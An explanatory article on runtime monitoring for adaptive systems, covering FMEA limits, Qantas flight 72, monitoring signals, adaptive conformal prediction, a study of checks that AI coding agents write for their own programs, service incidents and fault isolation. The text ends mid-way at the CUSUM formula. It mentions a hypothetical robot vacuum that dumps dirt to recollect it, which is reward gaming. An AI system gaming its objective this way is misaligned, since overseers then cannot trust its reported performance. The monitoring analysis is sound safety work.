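# Runtime monitoring as a safety mechanism for adaptive systems with unforeseen failure modes

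## What runtime monitoring is and why lists of failures fall short

Runtime monitoring means observing a machine or program while it operates and raising an alarm when its behaviour, or the conditions around it, depart from what its designers expected. It complements two checks that engineers make before a system enters service: testing, which samples the system's behaviour, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design meets a written requirement. A monitor covers fewer cases than a proof because it examines only the run that takes place, but it examines the real system in its real surroundings instead of a model. The simplest monitors are old, such as the watchdog timer, which restarts a computer that has stopped sending a regular signal. Monitoring is most needed for systems that learn or adjust themselves in use, because nobody can list beforehand all the ways they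 may fail.

A driverless delivery van that learns from its own driving is an *adaptive system*, meaning that its behaviour changes during use because it learns or adjusts its own parameters or program. Each time the van brakes, its software compares the distance it needed with the distance it had predicted, and corrects its estimate of braking force for that load and road surface. A *failure mode* is a particular way in which a system or part can fail, such as a wheel-speed sensor freezing at its last reading or a braking estimate becoming too high after a month of dry weather. The van's *nominal behaviour* is the behaviour that engineers recorded or modelled under the conditions for which they approved it, for example on trips made over one spring, below 40 km/h and with loads of up to 300 kg.

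A *runtime monitor* observes the van as it runs and raises an *alarm* according to a fixed or learned rule. A simple rule might raise the alarm if, over two seconds of braking, the van slows at less than 80 per cent of the predicted rate. A *false alarm* is one raised when nothing has changed, and the *detection delay* is the time from a change to the alarm. If a brake line bursts just as the van begins to brake from 30 km/h, this rule cannot trigger an alarm for two seconds, and a van that has barely slowed travels about 16 metres in that time. A shorter window would reduce the delay, but a bump or a noisy reading would then trigger more false alarms, and operators tend to switch off a monitor that stops the van needlessly.

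After the alarm, a *fallback* acts in the system's place. It can be a simpler controller, a stop or a human takeover. For the van, it could be a fixed braking program, with no learned parts, that brings the vehicle to the kerb. The fallback is meant to keep the van in its *safe set*, the states in which no harm has occurred, which here means that the van has hit nobody and nothing.

### Listing failures in advance

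Before deployment, safety engineers try to list what can go wrong. The standard method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). An analyst notes each component's function and the ways it can fail, then traces each failure's effect on the surrounding unit and on the whole system, often with an estimated failure rate. For the van's wheel-speed sensor, the entries might be "no signal", "frozen signal" and "noisy signal", each with a consequence for braking and a means of detection. Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event, such as "van does not stop", and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both methods give someone building a monitor a first list of things to watch.

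*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on an airliner accident, reviewed the weaknesses of these methods. An FMEA generally deals with one failure at a time. A system with 1,000 single failure modes has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible triples, even without considering the order or timing of the failures. Fault trees can include combinations, but only those the analyst thinks of. The report cited the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who attributed most errors in hazard analysis to a failure to foresee all the ways a hazard could occur. According to a 2006 NASA report, different engineers also often draw substantially different fault trees for the same system.

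All of this applies to systems that stay as they were on the day of approval. Adaptive systems add further trouble, and some of it starts outside the machine. Engineers can judge ordinary software against a fixed and known model of the computer that runs it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, saw here perhaps the most salient difference from AI systems, and above all from robots, whose surroundings are "at best partially known by the system designer". A proof about such a system has a conditional form:

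φ ⇒ ψ

Here φ stands for the assumptions about the environment and ψ for the required behaviour. For the van, φ could be "the coefficient of friction between tyre and road never falls below 0.4" and ψ "the van stops within 12 metres from 30 km/h". On black ice, with a coefficient near 0.1, the braking distance alone is about 35 metres. The proof is still valid, but it gives no assurance on black ice because φ is false there.

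Better or easier proofs do not remove this condition. A monitor can check φ while the van drives, but only if somebody thought to include friction in φ. Checking φ also does not help if ψ itself is wrong. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to collect as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container onto the floor and collects the same dirt again. A monitor that checked only the amount of dirt collected would not detect a problem.

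Learning makes the list go out of date. The FMEA entry for the van's braking estimate describes the estimate as it stood when the analyst wrote the entry, and the van has revised it several thousand times since. In agents that rewrite their own programs, the gap between what has changed and what a monitor can detect may be wider still. Learning theory offers probably approximately correct bounds, which guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule's error is at most ε. But Russell and colleagues pointed out that these bounds mostly assume examples drawn independently from one unchanging source, and that even then they need prohibitively large samples. The van's examples violate this assumption because what the van has already learned affects how it brakes, and so which examples it collects, and because road conditions change between winter and spring. Long service also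 exposes other kinds of faults. The longer companion agenda, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, lists among the most undesirable software bugs those that ordinary testing misses but that appear in larger settings given enough time, such as a slow accumulation of numerical error.

Hardware also wears as brake pads thin, sensors drift and connectors corrode, and an adaptive system may hide this wear by compensating for it. As its pads thin, the van learns to brake slightly earlier and harder. Its stopping distances still match its predictions, so a monitor that compares the two raises no alarm while the spare braking capacity for an emergency stop shrinks.

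### Qantas flight 72

The accident that ATSB investigated involved an Airbus A330 whose flight-control software followed fixed rules and did not learn. Its designers had taken great care to protect the software against bad data. That protection was itself a runtime check, and it failed to prevent the accident.

On 7 October 2008 the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. Three air data units supplied the flight computers with measurements such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Too large an angle stalls the wing, so the computers push the nose down when the angle exceeds a limit. A false high reading could therefore put an aircraft that was flying normally into a dive.

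The computers guarded against this by comparing the three angles 25 times a second. If one angle differed from the median by more than a set threshold for over a second, the computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. For control, they used the average of the angles from units 1 and 2. When either of these strayed from the median, even briefly, the computers ignored the current readings and held the last valid value for 1.2 seconds. Then they averaged whatever the two units were sending at that instant, without comparing the three angles or limiting how far the value could jump.

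This arrangement handled a sudden lasting error, a slow drift, a single spike, and further spikes during the hold, but it failed on flight 72.

1. At 04:40:26 Universal Time, unit 1 began to send intermittent false values for many quantities, with the air data marked as valid. Its processor was probably attaching the value of one quantity to the label of another.
2. Two minutes later a spike of about 50.6° in the angle of attack set off a hold. The true angle was about 2.3°, and the computers kept to that figure.
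3. The spike ended in less than a second, too soon for the computers to reject the unit.
4. When the 1.2 seconds ran out, a second spike was present. The computers averaged 50.6° and 2.3°, arrived at about 26°, and concluded that the aircraft was close to a stall.
5. At 04:42:27 they moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, 10° in the nose-down direction. The captain pulled back at once, but for about two seconds his input had no effect.

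The movement threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder dive came less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

The unit's manufacturer had completed an FMEA in 1992. Its engineers divided each module into the smallest functional groups of circuits, assigned failure rates to the components and worked out the effects of one hardware failure at a time. None of the failures they analysed led to frequent spikes. Airbus had also asked for the rates of ten kinds of faulty output across 53 quantities. One kind, "indeterminate output", was broad enough to include spikes, but the engineers never discussed intermittent ones. The manufacturer estimated that the unit's self-tests would detect 93.5 per cent of all failures, but they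 did not help here. The test for out-of-range values ran before the point where the corruption occurred, and the false angles were within the permitted range anyway.

In its safety assessment, Airbus had listed a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract. It identified only one cause, two units being wrong at the same time, and calculated the probability as below one in a billion per flight hour. It missed that a single unit could also cause the command, which was possible because of an earlier repair. During a test flight in December 1991, two sensors on one side of the fuselage had erred together and outvoted the correct one on the other side. Airbus redesigned the rule in response and introduced the 1.2-second hold.

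Airbus A330 and A340 aircraft flew more than 28 million hours with this rule, and flight 72 is the only known case in which it led to a dive. That is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, within the limit that certification guidance sets for an effect of this severity. The long record was good evidence that the accident was rare, but it did not reveal the flaw. For an adaptive system, such a record is not reliable evidence even of the rate, because the system may have changed since some of the hours were recorded.

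The ATSB judged that engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically trying every type of input in each mode of the algorithm, especially at the transitions between modes. That is feasible for a small, fixed rule but much harder for a learned program, whose modes nobody has written down and which may have acquired new ones since it was last examined. Flight 72 is therefore weak evidence against careful analysis, but it is rather strong evidence that even a check against bad data depends on assumptions about what bad data look like. The check on Flight 72 was in effect designed for false readings that either lasted more than a second or were gone when the hold expired. Airbus later removed the hold and added a check for oscillating values, which handles the pattern that engineers now know about.

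### Three claims a monitor might support

People who say that a monitor "works" may mean it shows that something has changed, that the system is now failing, or that the system has been safe at every moment. These claims need different evidence, and the timing of events on flight 72 illustrates how they differ.

A monitor can detect that something has changed using only a description of normal behaviour and a threshold for departures from it. The aircraft had alarms of this kind. Within seconds of the first false data, the autopilot disconnected, and a caution message soon reported a fault in the inertial part of unit 1, which measures the aircraft's motion and attitude. The alarms were correct and came about two minutes before the dive. But they did not indicate a problem with the flight controls, and the messages did not instruct the crew to switch off the unit's air data, the one action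 that would have prevented the dive. Airbus issued a procedure that included this step after the accident. When the same failure mode occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the air data after 28 seconds and the aircraft did not dive.

The claim that a system is failing, and not only changing, requires a definition of failure and evidence that ties the measured signal to it. A van that has learned to brake more smoothly has changed without failing. The A330's flight computers failed while doing what their design prescribed, so comparing their behavior with their specification would have revealed no deviation. The failure did eventually trigger an alarm. Each computer calculated its commands in two separate channels, which sampled the spikes at slightly different moments and so produced different results. About two seconds into the dive, this disagreement registered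 as a pitch fault, and a second computer took over the elevators. By then the injuries had either happened or become unavoidable.

A system has been safe throughout its operation if its state *x*(*t*) was in the safe set *S* at every time *t* from the start to the present. An alarm cannot establish this because it comes after the change. Someone must still show what the system could have done during the detection delay and whether the fallback had enough time left to act. The absence of an alarm cannot establish it either, since a monitor also raises no alarm when the failure is of a kind its rule does not detect.

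A claim of this sort can be true by luck. In September 2006, two years before the accident, the same air data unit on the same aircraft sent false data for about half an hour. The crew saw spurious stall warnings, but there was no reported effect on the flight path and nobody was hurt. The 1.2-second rule was already in place, and presumably no two spikes fell at the wrong interval.

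## Choosing what the monitor watches

The signal a monitor watches largely determines whether an alarm shows only that something has changed or also that the system is failing. A builder can monitor the data entering the system, its internal values, the actions it chooses, the gap between its predicted and measured response, the result of its task, or the distance left to a forbidden state. Signals closer to the input usually give more warning but are less closely tied to harm than signals closer to an accident.

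### Six signals, from input to accident

An *input* monitor compares incoming data with the conditions for which engineers approved the system, or with the data on which they trained it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built both kinds for a neural network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The first compared the aircraft's position and attitude, measured by other sensors, with fixed limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10°. The second measured each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and amount of edges, and rejected the picture if any of these values was more extreme than nearly all those in the training set. The second check is a simple form of *out-of-distribution detection*, the search for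 inputs unlike the training data.

The position check cannot detect fog or a blurred lens, because neither changes the aircraft's position. A badly aligned approach in clear weather may produce a picture of ordinary brightness, so a brightness check could miss it. Someone must also write down the limits or keep the training data, and the limits and data may not match. Only 64 per cent of the 12,212 pictures in the public training set that Dario and colleagues used lay inside their landing limits, and they had to discard the rest.

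A monitor that checks inputs against the training data can catch only some errors, even if its record of that data is perfect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) separates gaps in the data from gaps in the model, such as a traffic sign that a network failed to learn because of the training settings its developers chose. An input monitor can flag a sign that was absent from the data, but it would not be expected to flag one that was present and that the network never learned.

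*Internal activations* are the numbers that a network's intermediate layers compute. Dario and colleagues recorded these values just before the runway detector's output, kept those from correct detections, sorted them into groups and noted the range of each group. The monitor flags a new detection if its activations fall outside all these ranges. The method can catch an image that looks ordinary but that the network processes unusually. It misses errors whose activations resemble those of correct detections, and an alarm does not show whether the image was strange or the network misread a normal one. The builder needs access to the network's activations and a set of detections known to be correct. In an adaptive system, the recorded ranges may also become outdated each time the network learns.

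Watching *actions*, meaning the system's outputs or commands, requires no such access. A monitor can reject commands outside a permitted range, or detections that appear and disappear from one video frame to the next. It can also use the network's confidence scores, but Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) warned in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* that networks are often highly confident and wrong in unfamiliar situations. They surveyed monitors for perception networks and concluded that none covers all the risks. An action monitor misses valid actions taken in the wrong circumstances. The nose-down command on Qantas flight 72, for instance, would have been right in a real stall. To write the rules, the builder must know which actions are plausible, and when.

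A *residual* is the difference between what a model predicts and what instruments measure, such as the gap between the delivery van's expected and actual slowing. The monitor computes it continuously and tests whether it is larger than ordinary noise would explain. A large residual can reveal a burst brake line, a failed sensor or an icy road without a separate rule for each, provided the problem affects the measured response. This method requires a model of normal behaviour. If that model keeps learning, it can adjust to slow wear and hide it, as with the van's brake pads.

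A monitor of *task outcomes* measures whether the system does its job, for example by counting how many parcels the van delivers in an hour. The builder doesn't have to predict what might go wrong, because a frozen sensor and a bad software update can both lower the same count. The builder does need a result that software can read during operation and a normal level to compare it with. Some tasks have no such result. For example, a program that compiles a report usually cannot check whether the report is right. The monitor also misses harm that doesn't change the count, such as the van passing cyclists too closely while delivering every parcel on time, and it detects a problem only after some jobs have failed.

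The last candidate is the *distance to a forbidden state*. A rule that the van must never come within a metre of a pedestrian needs no list of causes, but an alarm at one metre comes too late. An alarm at 12 metres, the distance proved safe for a road with good grip, would also come too late on black ice, where the van would still reach the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. A threshold long enough for ice would halt the van constantly on a busy dry street. The builder therefore has to know where the van and the pedestrian are and predict where they will be, which brings back assumptions about friction, brakes and other road users.

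### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous ones

Much of the research on monitoring neural networks concerns out-of-distribution detection, because networks tend to make more errors on data unlike their training data. But unfamiliarity is an unreliable sign of danger. Dario and colleagues noted that a network may handle a new kind of input correctly and may also fail on a familiar one. An attacker can cause such a failure by altering a picture too slightly for a person to see.

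*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) shows that unfamiliar conditions can be harmless. The researchers trained a small neural network on a standard control problem, moving a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. They then changed the gravity or the pole's length or mass, and ran 100 simulations at each setting. A run was safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 time steps. Under many of the new settings, the cart and pole moved in ways very unlike anything in training but stayed well within these limits. The system coped on average with changes in the pole's mass, but did worse under stronger gravity and at certain pole lengths. An alarm for unfamiliar motion would have responded to the harmless changes much as it would to the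 harmful ones.

Lin and colleagues therefore monitored the safety requirement itself. Their method predicts how close the system will come to breaking it. For example, the requirement might be that a car avoids obstacles.

1. A learned predictor takes the car's last five states and forecasts the next five.
2. The monitor calculates a predicted safety value, ρ̂, by taking the smallest forecast distance to any obstacle and subtracting the minimum permitted distance. A negative value means that the car will come too close.
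3. It compares earlier forecasts with what then happened and derives a margin *C* that covers most of the recent errors on the optimistic side.
4. It raises an alarm if ρ̂ < *C*.

The margin adapts through a technique called adaptive conformal prediction. The monitor sets *C* so that a share δₜ of past errors exceed it, and after each step it updates that share:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target share of errors beyond the margin, which Lin and colleagues set at 0.1, and γ is the speed of adjustment, set at 0.005. eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. Each error beyond the margin lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which tends to widen the margin, and every other step raises δₜ by 0.0005. The monitor also saves the stretches it predicted badly. Another predictor trains on these, and the software picks whichever predictor suits the current motion.

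In one experiment, a simulated F1Tenth car, a small model racing car, used 21 laser distance readings to drive round a square corridor 1.5 metres wide. Lin and colleagues removed three or five of the readings or added noise. In the other experiment, a race car that had trained with one other vehicle on the track met up to five. With five readings missing, forecasts with no margin predicted 48 per cent of the violations of the minimum distance, while the full method predicted 94 per cent. The share predicted rose from 79 to 98 per cent under the heaviest noise and from 82 to 98 per cent with five other vehicles. On average, warnings came close to the maximum of five time steps ahead. However, the share of alarms followed by a real violation fell from practically all to 76 per cent with five readings missing, and from 71 to 59 per cent with five other vehicles.

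These results support watching the safety requirement directly, with some reservations. The 94 per cent figure comes from a monitor that had already trained on runs with missing readings. With the adaptive margin alone, which is closer to meeting a failure for the first time, the monitor predicted 56 per cent, no better than with a fixed margin. Lin and colleagues also assumed that the monitor had exact data on the car's state and every obstacle's position, so the missing readings impaired only the controller. On a real van, both might depend on the same damaged sensor. They compared their method with other ways of forecasting violations, but not with an out-of-distribution detector on the same runs.

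The method's mathematical guarantee holds however the data change, but it applies only to the average over time. With these settings, the margin is guaranteed to cover the error on at least a fraction 0.9 − 21/*T* of *T* steps, which is about 80 per cent over 200 steps but only 6 per cent over 25. The uncovered steps can cluster at the most dangerous moment, and in the experiments measured coverage dropped suddenly at places such as sharp corners.

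### Checks that AI agents write for their own programs

A vehicle's monitor can watch for forbidden distances, but software that plays a game or manages servers needs other signals, which its builder has to find. Increasingly, that builder is an AI agent. An agent can write a program for a task, run it, study its failures and revise it until it scores well. The program then runs alone, without a language model watching each step. If the environment changes, a person or a monitor must call the agent again to revise the program.

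*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested whether the programs' own checks would do this. It used five task domains: the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo, the survival game Craftax, a simulated web service whose need for servers varies with traffic, and AppWorld, a set of simulated applications from which the program compiles a daily report. Agents built on up to seven models wrote the programs, and the main results concern Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In some program formats, the agent was told to state what each rule relied on and to write a check of that assumption that ran at every step. A check counted as broken, and raised the alarm, once observations had contradicted it at least three times and more often than they had confirmed it.

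After development, Cao and colleagues froze each program and changed its environment. Isolated AI sessions, without access to the programs under test or their results, wrote all but nine of the changes. One change made Seaquest's divers swim away from the submarine meant to rescue them. Another made new servers take 15 minutes to start instead of three. Cao and colleagues kept a change only if they had evidence that the task was still possible.

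They needed a definition of failure that did not depend on any monitor. If *J*⁰ is a program's average score in the original environment and *J*⁻ its score after the change, the program has failed when

*J*⁻ < ½ *J*⁰

A *harmful change* is one that raises error or risk above a stated tolerance, which here is the loss of half the score. For AppWorld, a day counted as a success only if the whole report was correct. A monitor missed a failure if it raised the alarm in fewer than half of the test episodes, and its *miss rate* is the share of failures it missed.

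Cao and colleagues compared the programs' own checks with two external monitors. The outcome rule raised an alarm when an episode's success count fell below half the program's normal average. The general monitor recorded the usual ranges of many statistics, such as how often each kind of object moved or vanished, over 20 normal episodes. It raised an alarm when any statistic left its range. The table gives the results for Codex's programs, in per cent.

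| Domain (failures) | Missed by own checks | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by general monitor | Working programs with alarms: own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (168) | 52 | 7 | 5 | 23 | 11 | 69 |
| Kangaroo (22) | 55 | 9 | 18 | 8 | 0 | 58 |
| Web service (25) | 64 | 8 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 52 |
| AppWorld (28) | 89 | not available | 61 | 0 | not available | 40 |
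| Craftax (8) | 0 | 25 | 0 | 32 | 7 | 100 |

The last three columns cover programs that still worked after a change. The general monitor detected almost any kind of change, and in the first three domains it raised the alarm on 52 to 69 per cent of these programs, though none needed repair. In Craftax it raised the alarm on 68 per cent of days even without a change. The outcome rule did far better on both counts wherever the program could read its own success. Part of that advantage comes from the set-up, since the rule and the definition of failure both use a drop to half the normal level, but the result still shows that a crude count can work well when it measures the outcome that matters.

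The fleeing divers show how a correct check can miss a failure. One Codex program relied on the assumption that touching a diver adds one to the number on board. After the change, the submarine never touched a diver, so the check had nothing to test. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to none, but there was no alarm in any of the ten episodes. The failure was visible elsewhere in the records, such as in how often the number of divers on board changed. When Cao and colleagues kept the programs fixed and added 32 such statistics chosen at random, the share of missed failures in Seaquest fell to 4 per cent. Changing the threshold for contradictions did not produce a usable alarm.

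Cao and colleagues also added one paragraph to the instructions for new Codex sessions, explaining that the program would run unattended and that only a failed check could call the agent back. In Seaquest, the miss rate fell from 69 to 6 per cent. All 16 of the new programs checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit, which none of the programs written under the standard instructions did. Without these progress checks, their miss rate would have been 70 per cent. In AppWorld, where a program cannot observe whether its report is right, the miss rate fell from 95 per cent to zero because the new programs compared answers obtained by independent methods. Cao and colleagues had predicted that miss rates would stay high in both domains, and they reported that these predictions failed.

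Three open models given the same paragraph in AppWorld still missed between 84 and 100 per cent of failures. Asking for wide coverage did not help either. When Codex was told to record every kind of object and the range of every number, the resulting Seaquest monitors missed nothing but raised the alarm in 99.8 per cent of unchanged episodes.

The missed failures mattered because the agents could usually repair them. When called without any hint of what had changed, Codex repaired 69 of 77 unreported failures in Seaquest and all of those in the web service and AppWorld. Cao and colleagues then replayed ten-day Seaquest deployments in which a harmful change arrived before the fourth day. Without a call, the programs achieved 35 per cent of their normal total. Their own checks raised this to 46 per cent, the general monitor to 81 per cent, and a call on the day of the change to 86 per cent.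 In the web service, the general monitor remained the better choice until the loss from a repair session equalled 3.7 days of work. Needless calls are tolerable in such settings, but much less so when each alarm makes a van block a road.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Five changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures, so the results depend heavily on which changes the catalogue contained. The 95 per cent interval for the miss rate runs from 32 to 71 per cent in Seaquest and from 13 to 91 per cent in Kangaroo. The outside monitors also had normal episodes for comparison, which the programs' own checks lacked. With the same reference data and a count of how often each check applied, those checks would have had a miss rate of 15 per cent in Seaquest. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what checks agents write when nobody has explained the purpose and only the task score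 decides which version is kept than of whether they can write good ones.

### Two changes in service

Operators of deployed systems cannot choose the changes they face, and in two well-documented cases people noticed the trouble before any automatic monitor did.

In August 2025, three faults degraded the answers of Claude, Anthropic's language model. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, attributes them to the software and hardware that served the model. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for one version, Sonnet 4, to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine change in load balancing on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Deployments on 25 and 26 August introduced the other two faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters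 into answers to English questions, and the other exposed a compiler bug that could remove the most probable next word from consideration.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only when the complaints grew more frequent and persistent late in the month. Engineers released the first routing fix on 4 September. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident log, lists the incident as resolved on 17 September.

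Anthropic's monitoring included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, but these did not reveal the faults. Anthropic said that the evaluations were noisy and that Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, so a test that scored the final result could miss it. It also said that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which things had gone wrong. The faults would also have been hard to detect from the overall success rate, which would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points even if every misrouted request in early August had failed completely. Yet the same users were affected repeatedly, because the system tended to send later messages in a conversation to the same wrong server.

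An outcome signal can measure the right thing and still be too coarse. Separate counts for each server group might have shown the routing error much sooner, and a simple output check could find Thai characters in an English answer. Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters, developed more sensitive evaluations and planned to run evaluations continuously on the live system.

The second example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a program used in many American hospitals. It scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the alerts before and after each hospital system's first case of COVID-19. In the three weeks after that case, the number of patients fell by 35 per cent while daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to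 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

At the University of Michigan, nurses reported too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, called the alerts spurious in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* and explained that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

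The count of alerts is weaker evidence than that explanation suggests. It shows a change and a heavier burden on staff, but Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were accurate. They also noted that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The figures do suggest that the share of patients with an alert would be a useful signal and easy to monitor. It was 9 or 10 per cent in each of the eight weeks before the first case, and had already reached 15 per cent two weeks after it. A limit on that share might have prompted a review somewhat before the nurses' complaints led to the pause, although such a limit is easy to choose in hindsight, and data from a single hospital would be noisier.

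Watching the model's inputs would have been a less certain remedy. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a 2025 study of hospital data, found a shift during the pandemic and others when doctors changed how often they ordered certain blood tests. But its monitor detected no shift when two hospitals upgraded to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage.

The sepsis model also shows the limits of comparing a system with its normal behaviour. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute summarised an evaluation of pre-pandemic records from 2018 and 2019. The model had missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 per cent of patients. A monitor that used that period as its baseline would not have flagged this poor performance, because it was normal for the model.

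### Assembling a small set of signals

Each signal a monitor watches adds its own false alarms, so adding more signals does not always improve the monitor. A builder needs a few signals that fail for different reasons, and can choose them in this order.

1. Write down the outcomes that must not happen and find a measurable distance to each. Work out how long the fallback needs, and set the alarm at least that far ahead. For the van this means the gap to the nearest person, minus the stopping distance on the road as it is now.
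2. Add a measure of whether the task still succeeds, with a deadline, so that an absence of results also raises an alarm. Split it by route, server or user group if a local fault could disappear in the average. Where the program cannot see its own success, compare two independent ways of obtaining the same answer, or insert test cases with known answers.
3. Add one earlier signal that suits the most likely gap in the other two. The van's stopping distance depends on grip and brakes, so a braking residual is a sensible choice. The model behind it should stay as it was at approval, so that wear remains visible. For a camera system, a check on inputs may be more useful.
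4. For every signal, name a failure that would leave it unchanged and see whether another signal would reveal it. Look for shared sensors and shared assumptions. Count how often each check actually has something to test, since the one for the rescued divers failed by never applying.
5. Run the candidates on normal records, on harmless changes and on harmful changes that their author has not seen. Measure misses and needless alarms separately, and drop any signal that adds alarms without catching further failures.
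6. Match the response to what the signal can establish. An unfamiliar input may justify an inspection or a lower speed, whereas a shrinking distance to a pedestrian calls for the fallback at once.
7. Give users and staff an easy way to report trouble, and record the time, place and software version with each report. Anthropic had the complaints but no clear way to connect them with its recent changes.

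## Detecting an abrupt change in sensors, actuators or surroundings

To turn prediction errors, or residuals, into an alarm, an engineer builds a model that predicts each measurement, records how large the residuals normally are, adds up the evidence that they have become unusual, and chooses how much evidence should trigger the alarm. Statisticians developed the last two steps for factory quality control, and their results let the engineer calculate in advance how quickly a detector can respond to a change. The calculation assumes that the residuals change suddenly from one known pattern to another.

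### Residuals and their normal range

Residuals are rarely zero even in a healthy system, so, as *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) explains, a monitor needs a statistical test to decide when a residual has changed significantly. *Selective Sliding Mode Control Enhances Robustness of Aerial Robots Under Disturbances* (2026) gives an example from drones. The residual there is the force implied by the accelerometer minus the estimated rotor thrust, and it stays above zero even in still air because the thrust estimate is slightly wrong.

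For the delivery van, the residual is the predicted slowing minus the measured slowing, so a positive value means weaker braking than expected. Engineers drive the van under the approved conditions and calculate the mean and standard deviation of the residuals. If the mean is zero and the standard deviation is 0.2 m/s² when the model predicts a slowing of 5 m/s², a 4 per cent loss of braking force shifts the residual by one standard deviation, and a 20 per cent loss shifts it by five. The recorded drives have to cover the full range of loads, speeds and surfaces, because a baseline from a week of empty trips would cause a false alarm the first time the van was fully loaded.

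### Telling a broken sensor from a weak brake

A single residual can show that braking has changed but seldom shows why. *Actuators* are the parts that move the machine, such as brakes and motors. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) models actuator faults as changes to the motion, whereas a sensor fault corrupts only the measurement. However, a sensor fault can change the motion too once a controller acts on the false reading. On Qantas flight 72, for example, a sensor fault led to a dive within seconds.

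Comparing several residuals helps because each fault affects only some of them. The table shows four comparisons the van could make while braking on a level road.

| Fault or change | Accelerometer against wheel speed | Accelerometer against slowing predicted from brake pressure | Brake pressure against commanded pressure | Accelerometer against satellite speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen wheel-speed sensor | disagree | agree | agree | agree |
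| Leaking brake line | agree | agree | disagree | agree |
| Worn brake pads | agree | disagree | agree | agree |
| Faulty accelerometer | disagree | disagree | agree | disagree |
| Icy road, wheels slipping | disagree | disagree | agree | agree |

Each row is what *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) calls the *signature* of a fault. *Fault isolation* means finding the signature that matches the observed pattern. If two faults have the same signature, the engineer cannot distinguish them by adjusting the thresholds. Without the satellite comparison, the van could not distinguish a faulty accelerometer from ice. *A Data-driven Approach to Actuator and Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Estimation* (2016) uses the reverse arrangement, a bank of filters in which each filter responds to every fault except one. The filter that does not respond identifies the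 fault.

Both arrangements can fail when faults occur simultaneously. A frozen wheel-speed sensor and worn pads together produce the same row as ice. The sign of the residual can sometimes distinguish the two cases, because on ice the wheels slow faster than the van, while a frozen sensor shows no slowing. The residual's direction also helps in the drone study, where an added payload produced a residual mainly along the axis of thrust and wind produced one mainly at right angles to it.

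The sign or direction of a deviation can distinguish two faults only if they differ in it. *Information-Driven Fault Detection and Identification for Multi-Agent Spacecraft Systems* (2025) uses the ratio of actual to expected effects. In its worked example, a spacecraft that moves 0.15 units instead of 0.10 has a ratio above one, which suggests an actuator fault. A sensor that has lost 30 per cent of its sensitivity has a ratio of 0.7. But a weak actuator also gives a ratio below one, so the ratio alone would not distinguish it from the degraded sensor.

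All these methods identify faults from a list. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), a paper presenting a dataset of drone anomalies, describes wheeled robots that use a separate Kalman filter for each failure mode of the tyres, gyroscopes or wheel encoders. A Kalman filter is an algorithm that combines predictions with noisy measurements. An unlisted failure may produce a pattern that matches no listed fault, in which case the monitor should report an unknown fault. The pattern may also match a listed fault, which would send a mechanic to the wrong part.

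### Page's cumulative sum test

The simplest test raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a limit, commonly three standard deviations above the mean. At 50 readings a second, a healthy van with normally distributed residuals would set off a false alarm about every 15 seconds. Raising the limit to 5.7 standard deviations reduces false alarms to one per 1,000 hours, but the test would then take over four hours on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Because it checks each reading separately, it ignores the evidence from many slightly high readings in a row.

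In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a test that keeps this information, the cumulative sum or *CUSUM*:

*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + log [*f*₁(*x*ₜ) / *f*₀(*x*ₜ)]), with *W*₀ = 0

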